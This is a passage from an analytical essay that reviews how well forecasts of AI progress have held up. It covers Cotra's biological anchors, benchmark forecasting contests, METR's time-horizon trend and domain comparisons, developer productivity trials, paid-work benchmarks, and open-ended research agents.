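Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had not assumed present methods would produce AGI. She had argued that her estimate could be a useful median even if developers took a very different path.

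Looking back, Alexander thinks Cotra was right to expect smooth, measurable progress from more computing power, and that no change of method on the scale Yudkowsky described has happened. But he credits Yudkowsky with being right about the direction of the error. The strange anchors mattered little, since the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and using only the anchor based on a human brain that plans over hours to days gives almost the same date.

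Other critics had already identified the model's growth rates as its weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on just one or two of them, one of which came from a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and said that the model was overconfident because it treated its growth rates as fixed numbers. Cotra's published distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

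Some readers suspect that the growth rate was not the real cause, and that if Cotra had used a higher one, she might have adjusted something else until the date seemed respectable. Alexander considered this but became less convinced as he looked into the details, because only one suitable study of algorithms existed when Cotra was writing.

AGI, on most definitions, has not arrived, so none of these verdicts is based on comparing Cotra's date with the true one. Crox tested her growth rates against measurements, and they were wrong. But her forecast of the 2050s counts as a mistake only because most forecasters now expect AGI sooner. The corrected answer of 2030 is also a forecast, and it relies on the same untested assumption that a certain amount of effective compute is enough for AGI.

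### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmark forecasts can be checked within a few years, so their record is much clearer. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best AI scores on several tests for each of the next four summers. One test was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

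| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, but Minerva, a Google model, did so earlier. Google had trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, let it write out its reasoning, and taken the most common answer from many attempts. These methods required no new theory of intelligence, but forecasters could not have seen them in the earlier scores.

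The contest also included a test of recognizing images altered to fool the program, on which AI improved slightly more slowly than the forecasters expected. Raising every forecast to allow for faster progress would have improved the ones for mathematics but made the one for altered images worse.

In a 2024 study, David Owen of Epoch AI measured how much averaging across tasks improves predictions of benchmark scores. He fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much computing power. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 23 tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks in the wider BIG-Bench collection.

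Part of the difference arises because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. If the errors on 23 tasks were each about 18 points and independent, the average would be off by less than 4 points. Owen's 6-point figure suggests that the errors are partly correlated, though the 6-point and 18-point figures cover different sets of tasks. A forecaster can therefore predict an index accurately without understanding any of the abilities it measures. Predictions for single tasks were still clearly better than guessing.

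Steinhardt's contest and Owen's study tested different things, which helps explain why the contest went so badly and the study fairly well. Owen knew how much computing power each model had used, while Steinhardt's forecasters had to guess what developers would build and did not foresee an improvement in method.

### METR's trend after 20 months

METR's time horizon is now the best test of a published trend line. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the leading model's horizon at about an hour, with a doubling time of seven months. By November 2026, 20 months later, the trend implied a horizon of

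1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At the old pace, the horizon would have reached 27 hours in about December 2027, so less than two years after the forecast was made, it was more than a year behind.

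The choice of period made a large difference to the forecast. Kwa and colleagues had seen signs of faster growth in 2024 but used the whole record for their main forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for shorter periods, for the original 170 tasks and for a revised set of 228. The table uses each doubling time to project from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 to November 2026.

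| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | Original | 212 days | 7 hours |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 48 hours |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 115 hours |

The middle row comes closest to 27 hours, but this is not a great success for extrapolation. Only the first row was available in March 2025, because the others include models released later that year. Even in January 2026, nobody had a principled way to choose among the rows.

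Comparing 7 hours with 27 is also inexact, because METR changed the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on the revised set, which has too few tasks that are hard for the newest models. The 27 hours come from newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. Results from the two sets are not fully consistent. Extrapolating back 20 months from 27 hours, at one doubling every 3.6 months, gives a horizon of 34 minutes in March 2025, when METR had measured about an hour. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and growth from there to 27 hours in nine months would mean one doubling about every eight months, less than half the speed that METR reports.

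The human task times are another weak point. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount.

Changing the tasks can also change the estimates for models already measured. When METR moved to the revised set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper, although the models were the same. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different range of difficulty, a natural result of adding tasks without strict rules for choosing them. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error, but some of the apparent error in the 2025 forecast must come from the change in tasks.

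Overstated progress cannot explain the whole error. Progress would have to have been overstated almost fourfold for the seven-month trend to be right, and Epoch AI also found an acceleration in its own index, which METR's tasks do not determine. The seven-month figure was wrong mainly because it averaged a slow period and a fast one. Epoch AI attributes the faster pace to reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Kwa and colleagues published their paper six months later, and most of their data points came from before the change. Since then, AI has also begun to speed up AI research, at least at Anthropic, which a trend fitted to earlier data could not take into account.

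People who knew about the acceleration still tended to expect too little. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that Cotra revised her 2026 predictions a month after publishing them, because software agents were already improving faster than she had allowed for. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* noted in early 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year, but expected that growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent quick gains to developers moving computing power into reinforcement learning (training by reward), and argued that this could not continue once such training took up a large share of their budgets. In November, METR reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The slowdown had not come by then, but the forecast runs through 2027.

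In 2025, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's study showed little about AGI except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong. The claim about aggressive forecasts has held up less well than the rest, because the measured trend is now faster than the pace that had seemed to rule out early dates for AGI.

### From benchmarks to automated research

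Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later helped write *AI 2027*, proposed what he called the "benchmarks plus gaps" argument, a way to use a benchmark to forecast something people care about. Its endpoint, which is more definite than AGI, is AI that makes the search for better algorithms about five times as fast as it would be without any AI built after 2024. Lifland thought this would require AI to take over nearly all research engineering and to choose experiments at least as well as a middling researcher at a leading company.

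He started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, and gave about a 50% chance that AI would saturate it by the end of 2025. He then listed the gaps that could remain. A model might still fail on longer projects, on work with slow or unclear feedback, or on very large codebases, or it might cost too much. He estimated how long developers would need to close each gap and added some time for gaps nobody had thought of. He considered it quite plausible that they would reach the endpoint by the end of 2028.

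Identifying the abilities the benchmark leaves out is an improvement on drawing a line to AGI, but it is hard to estimate how fast those gaps will close. A programmer who used language models every day replied that developers train for whatever they can measure, so abilities with good benchmarks improve unusually fast. The gaps are by definition abilities without good benchmarks, so if the programmer is right, it is a mistake to assume that they will close as fast as benchmark scores rise. The programmer also pointed out that models already outscored most people on coding tests but could not do a programmer's job unaided for even an hour. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that RE-Bench problems do not require new concepts, so AI might automate only the less important part of AI research. Lifland's allies replied that the published literature is full of promising ideas that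 nobody has had time to test.

Kinniment and colleagues found that by November 2026 models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The benchmark half of Lifland's argument has therefore largely come true, whether or not AI met his date for RE-Bench. The other half has not come true so far. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, well short of Lifland's five times, although the two figures have different baselines and Lifland's date is still two years away.

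METR also tested judgement, one of the hardest gaps to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR did see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but no one has a long enough series of results to say how fast these abilities are improving. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by the weak results and said that much more work was needed to understand them.

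*AI 2027* set out a sequence of such predictions in a dated story, and its accuracy so far depends heavily on which predictions one checks. In early 2026 its authors checked their quantitative predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they expected. For example, they had predicted that an AI agent would score 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best score was about ten points lower. Nine months later, METR published a report on Anthropic that, by Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate, put the speed-up of AI research several months ahead of the story.

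*AI 2027* was less accurate about the length of tasks AI could complete. It predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam compared this with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI, where models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes and nine minutes respectively, and concluded that the forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* had expected a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones, but not such a large one. Overall, benchmark scores rose more slowly than the scenario predicted, but it was too cautious about research and far too optimistic about everyday tasks. Any single grade for the scenario would depend on how these results are weighted.

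### How forecasters now read the record

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, pushed his own dates back after it appeared. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he wrote in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all. Cotra said that some of the evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year, but she agreed that the debate most urgently needed more and better evidence.

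Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, announced a similar change of mind on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. The forecast assumes that AI will advance in AI research as it has in mathematics, and that other fields will then follow. Steinhardt's contest somewhat supports the first assumption, since forecasters underestimated MATH scores the most. It supports the second less, because mathematics has answers that a computer can check.

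Ege Erdil, who has long expected slower progress, took part in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil also extrapolated, but from the number of broad abilities that AI had gained over the previous decade or so, such as playing games, using language and reasoning. Each had taken about a thousandfold increase in computing power. Developers would soon run short of money, chips and electricity for more increases of that size, so he expected only one or two more such abilities by about 2030. If fully replacing a human worker requires several, it will take much longer. The weakness of this method is that the count depends on how broadly one defines an ability, and a finer list would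 include many more for the same decade.

Patel and Erdil have different corrections to make in light of past forecasts. Over the past five years, forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and METR's time horizon, and Cotra underestimated effective compute, which is a reason to make every predicted date earlier. But Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and Moravec's and Vinge's predictions were also too early. All three were wrong about which further abilities general intelligence requires, and no later measurement of computing power or task length has shown what those abilities are.

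## Comparisons across kinds of task and in paid work

If a single quantity drives AI progress, systems that get better at programming should also get better at other work, and employers should notice. AI's abilities are uneven. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* describes how Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked several chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away. They told him to walk, even though he needed to take his car there. A few months earlier, AI from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

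Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence" and contrasts it with people, whose abilities improve together from birth to adulthood. But a forecast can still be accurate when abilities are very uneven. Whether the weak abilities are improving, and how fast, matters more to a forecaster.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the time-horizon trend in nine existing benchmarks, which covered science questions, mathematics contests, programming, computer use, video and self-driving. METR relied mostly on published scores and added a term for guessing to its usual formula:

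P(success) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% for a question with four options. As before, *h* is the model's horizon, *t* is the time people need, and α describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage for each model, and many combinations of *h* and α could produce it. In those cases METR set α to 0.6, the average value for its own tasks, and solved for the horizon that matched the score.

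The human times were often rough. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on problems from the MATH benchmark. For a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, he assumed that the longest question took five times as long as the shortest.

| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
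| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

A time horizon isn't meaningful for video because longer videos are only slightly harder for AI. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 16 hours long. METR had a similar problem with SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

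The short horizons for computer use were more surprising, because the tasks are easy for people. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI*, people completed about 73% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems managed a little over 40%. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR noted that these errors, which seem like a narrow problem developers could fix, might not explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, where models receive the structure of a web page as text.

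### Differences in level and in growth

In these results, the fields' horizons differ greatly in length but, apart from self-driving, less in how fast they grow. Differences in growth are much worse for a forecast. If two fields' horizons both double every four months, a field whose horizon is 50 times shorter is only 23 months behind. This is consistent with METR's graphs, where computer use is about two years behind mathematics and software.

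The table shows how long three imaginary fields would take to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours.

| Field | Horizon now | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading field | 1 hour | 4 months | 30 months |
| Same growth from a lower level | 1.2 minutes | 4 months | 52 months |
| Same level with slower growth | 1 hour | 20 months | 148 months |

The slowly growing field starts level with the leader and finishes almost ten years later. The ratio between their horizons doubles every five months. On Reeves's definition, AGI would not arrive until fields like this one had also finished.

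Self-driving is METR's only clear example of slow growth, and it may be a poor guide to office work. The data came from a single company's cars and measured the time between failures, which is closer to reliability than to the length of a project. METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

It also warned that the fields it studied were mostly ones where AI was doing well. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test. Researchers can run and score most benchmark tasks cheaply, so developers can easily train models on similar ones. People may also tend to build benchmarks for fields that are about to improve. Both tendencies would make progress look faster and more uniform than it is across the economy. In a later note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) repeated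 that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude.

Growth is also easier to measure than level within METR's own tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's participants were consistently faster or slower than typical workers, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR found more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, it has underestimated how long those tasks take, and the true trend is steeper.

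### Profiles of abilities

Researchers can also list the abilities that make up general intelligence and score each one, instead of comparing tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used classification of human abilities, and scores each out of 10.

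| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled while three of the ten abilities did not change. This is close to the imaginary index in which nine faculties rise and the tenth stays the same, so it is some of the best evidence for the compression objection. But it compares only two models, and some of the gains came from product decisions, since the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not process sound and therefore got zero for hearing.

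Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth. But the score then depends on how they divided the mind into abilities. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory accounts for 30% of the total. If we merge those three into one and weight the eight abilities equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 65%.

The zero for storing memories is harder to deal with. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for this ability and still have a kind of amnesia, unable to learn an employer's preferences or remember last week's mistake. Developers partly compensate by letting models read very long records of past work. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strong ability to hide a weak one.

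A geometric mean penalises zeros much more heavily than an ordinary average does:

(*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*₁₀)^(1/10)

A geometric mean is zero if any component is zero, so GPT-5 gets 0% instead of 57%. If it had scored a single point for storing memories, its geometric mean would have been 49%. Because such a small improvement can raise the score so much, the geometric mean would be a poor measure to extrapolate. But an ordinary average lets a high score in mathematics offset an inability to store memories. The right rule depends on how much the missing ability limits the others in practice, which the scores do not measure.

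Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also lists ten abilities, but different ones: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then ranking each system against the adults on each ability. This avoids weighting the abilities, but ranks do not show how far apart the systems are. Google DeepMind also offered prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where it thought existing tests were weakest. An index built from existing benchmarks therefore provides little information about these five abilities.

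Even a single ability on such a list can include different skills. Besides the box-searching test, Haznitrama and colleagues gave models Raven's matrices, in which the player completes a pattern, and a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. The best models matched or beat people on all three tests when the tests were in text. They did worse with images, while people did much better on the image version of Raven's matrices (81%) than on the text version (about 43%).

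People and models also made different mistakes. In the box search, people mostly forgot where they had looked, and their scores rose almost to the maximum when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record and still reopened boxes already shown to be empty. Equal scores for spatial working memory would therefore not mean that people and models had the same weakness. The human results come from only nine to eleven people on each test, apart from the 81%, which comes from an earlier study.

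### Programmers using AI

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised controlled trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, even though programming should be the easiest place to find gains in real work, since the time horizon mostly measures programming. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects, mostly ones they had contributed to for years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

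The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

METR then tried to reconcile this with its own trend, which put the best model's horizon at about an hour. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from the same kind of project. The model's code passed the project's automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was usable as it stood. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few tests and untidy code, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt. A benchmark that only ran the tests would have counted the passing attempts as complete successes.

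METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results the following February. Ten of the original developers took part again, and AI now reduced their working time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both results are consistent with no effect.

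Both estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without it. AI presumably helps most with those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who applied. It concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial could not show how much.

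The two trials are therefore consistent with the forecasters' view that gains in paid work lag behind gains on benchmarks. They also show that the time horizon can rise without any gain in the field it measures, at least for people who have knowledge of their own code that models lack.

### Office assignments and freelance projects

Two other tests compare AI's work with that of paid professionals. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) contains 1,320 assignments from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the assignments, and other professionals judged the work without knowing which came from AI. In OpenAI's first run, the judges rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 48% of cases. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached 71%.

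Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, obtained a far lower figure that autumn. They collected 240 projects from freelancers, each with the original brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects included architecture, product design, video animation, game development and data analysis. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

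In late 2025, a forecaster could therefore have put AI's success rate at paid work at either 71% or 2.5%, depending on the benchmark. GDPval's assignments take a professional about seven hours on average, include most of the necessary background, and usually end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The freelance projects took an average of 29 hours, and many required sound, video or three-dimensional models. Some of the agents' submissions were incomplete or contained files that would not open. Paid work is at least as varied as academic tests, which helps explain Zhu's finding that economic benchmarks do not form a factor of their own.

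The freelance scores then rose quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

We can convert these scores into rough time horizons with METR's method. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. If success falls with length as it does on METR's software tasks, with α at 0.6 per doubling, a score of 2.5% implies a horizon of about 10 minutes and a score of 41.3% one of nearly eight hours. The horizon would then have doubled every 2.2 months, faster than METR's trend for software. This result depends heavily on α, and with an α of 1.2 the doubling time would be about 4.5 months.

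In 2025, METR said it did not know whether fields with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. The freelance projects are now the best evidence that at least some of them catch up. These projects include much design and media work that computers cannot fully check, so the gains are hard to dismiss as a by-product of training on checkable problems. But each project comes with a brief and a deadline, and someone else has already decided what the client needs.

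### Work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more direct record of how AI performs in ordinary work. It estimates how often coding agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. The first two rows of the table give these estimates. The other two give rough time horizons, calculated by fitting METR's curve to the two success rates and treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

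| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies 3.8-fold growth over the same period, so AI improved somewhat more slowly on real work than on benchmark tasks, but in much the same way. The 80% horizon hardly grew. It lies well outside the range of task lengths in the table, so the exact figures are unreliable, but Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

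A forecaster and a critic could each cite these data accurately, because the agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. One possible reason is that some failures don't depend on a task's length. An ambiguous instruction from a researcher or a broken tool may make an agent fail at a ten-minute task as easily as at a five-hour one. Naam adjusted for such problems and still got only 16 minutes.

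Naam calculates that forecasts based on the Epoch Capabilities Index overestimate the 80% horizon 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Much of this gap may arise because the sources measure different people's time. METR compares its time horizon to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do. If OpenAI's researchers have the same 5- to 18-fold advantage over such people that METR's engineers had on their own code, the unexplained gap shrinks from 33-fold to between about twofold and sevenfold. A constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by less than a year at recent rates. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more serious, because no fixed correction can account for it.

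The results also varied by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis, and 43% for work on research infrastructure.

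Code for running models had the lowest success rate, even though it is much easier to check automatically than communication. This is odd if you expect AI to do best wherever a computer can check the result. The tasks may have differed in length, and people may be easier to satisfy with a message than with a piece of infrastructure. In either case, being checkable is only one of the things that make a task easy for AI.

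### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They think measurements of progress towards automated research mostly use tasks that are easy to score, and so miss the part of research that will hold automation back.

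A plausible cause is training that rewards models for answers a computer can check. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes Karpathy's rule that the more verifiable a job is, the more easily this training can automate it. Newsroom America cites the choice of a new research direction as an example at the other extreme, because success is hard to define and may take a long time to confirm.

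Kapoor and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, more credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

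The agent did all the engineering without help, and its first ideas were close to those of the human authors. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented these as findings. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half its credit. Kirgis and colleagues had told it to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and often identified the same faults that the authors later did. The agent usually responded by adding a caveat and carrying on.

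These failures look like poor judgement about what would answer the question, which the usual benchmarks cannot detect. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions while running in OpenAI's own agent software, so the cause was probably not one company's model or tools. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach.

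In 2025, a workshop had already accepted a paper by an AI system, Sakana's AI Scientist, and a main conference had accepted an AI paper from a company called Intology. Kirgis and colleagues think such results show little, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that succeed. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

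Task length alone does not explain why the research agents failed. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier test in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This required many steps in the real world, and the agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. However, that task was clearly finished once the app was in the store, while nobody could give the research agents an equally clear sign that they had finished.

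Ten days after Kapoor's article, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on checkable ones. This is compatible with Kapoor's claim. If success rises from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 15% on hard-to-score tasks, both have improved and the gap has grown from 35 points to 75. But in this example the hard-to-score rate has also tripled, while the checkable rate has little room left to rise, so the gap could soon narrow.

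The evidence for a chasm is therefore better than the evidence that it is growing. Kirgis and colleagues measured open-ended research at roughly one point in time, and METR's finding that its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful is also a single result. To show growth, someone would have to repeat the same open-ended tests on successive models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. Results on the freelance projects are the closest to such a series so far, and they improved faster than one would expect from the word "chasm", although a client's brief leaves much less open than a research question does.

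### Missing ability and slow adoption

When AI has little effect on a company's output, people who expect slow progress often conclude that AI lacks some ability, while people who expect fast progress often answer that companies have not yet learned to use it. We can partly separate these explanations by looking at cases where adoption is not the obstacle.

OpenAI's researchers are hardly slow adopters of AI. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Yet their agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Slow adoption doesn't explain the rejected research papers and failed freelance projects either, since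 the researchers who ran those studies gave all of the work to AI and only judged the results.

Other delays would remain even if AI could do every task. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check that a drug is safe. Faster discovery would just lengthen the queue for trials unless the trials also became faster. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, concludes more generally that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

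Some obstacles are hard to classify as problems of either adoption or ability. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on one another and on other people, that goals can change halfway through a project, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. A company could adapt to AI by reorganising its work into self-contained tasks with clear instructions, which would make these problems of adoption, or developers could build AI that copes with the confusion as an experienced employee does, which would make them problems of ability. Companies could reorganise even if developers never built such AI, so AI might take over a lot of paid work while remaining bad at some of what people now do.

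Slow adoption is evidence against a forecast that AI will have transformed the economy by a certain date, but not against a forecast of AGI, if AGI means a system that can do the work. As scores in controlled tests rise, slow adoption should explain more of any remaining shortfall in AI's economic effect. In October 2025, an employer who gave no freelance projects to AI lost almost nothing by it, because the best agent failed at 39 out of 40. By November 2026, the best model could do about two in five, so an employer who still gave it none had some reason other than the model's inability to do the work.

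## Tests of abilities said to be missing

The compression objection is easiest to test when a critic names an ability that AI lacks and says in advance what would show that AI had acquired it. Critics most often name abilities that involve learning, such as picking up an unfamiliar task quickly, forming new concepts, or learning from little data. AI has done much better on some of these tests than the critics expected, but a few of their predictions still hold.

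### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which distinguishes skill from the efficiency of acquiring it. Developers can make a program good at almost any single task by giving it enough data or building in enough knowledge. Skill is therefore poor evidence of intelligence unless we also know how much experience and built-in knowledge went into it. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not have learned draughts, so by Chollet's definition it had almost no intelligence.

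Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure learning efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), memorising answers should not help, because every puzzle has its own rule and the official scores come from unpublished puzzles. The rules use only very basic ideas, for example that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and about five minutes to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025.

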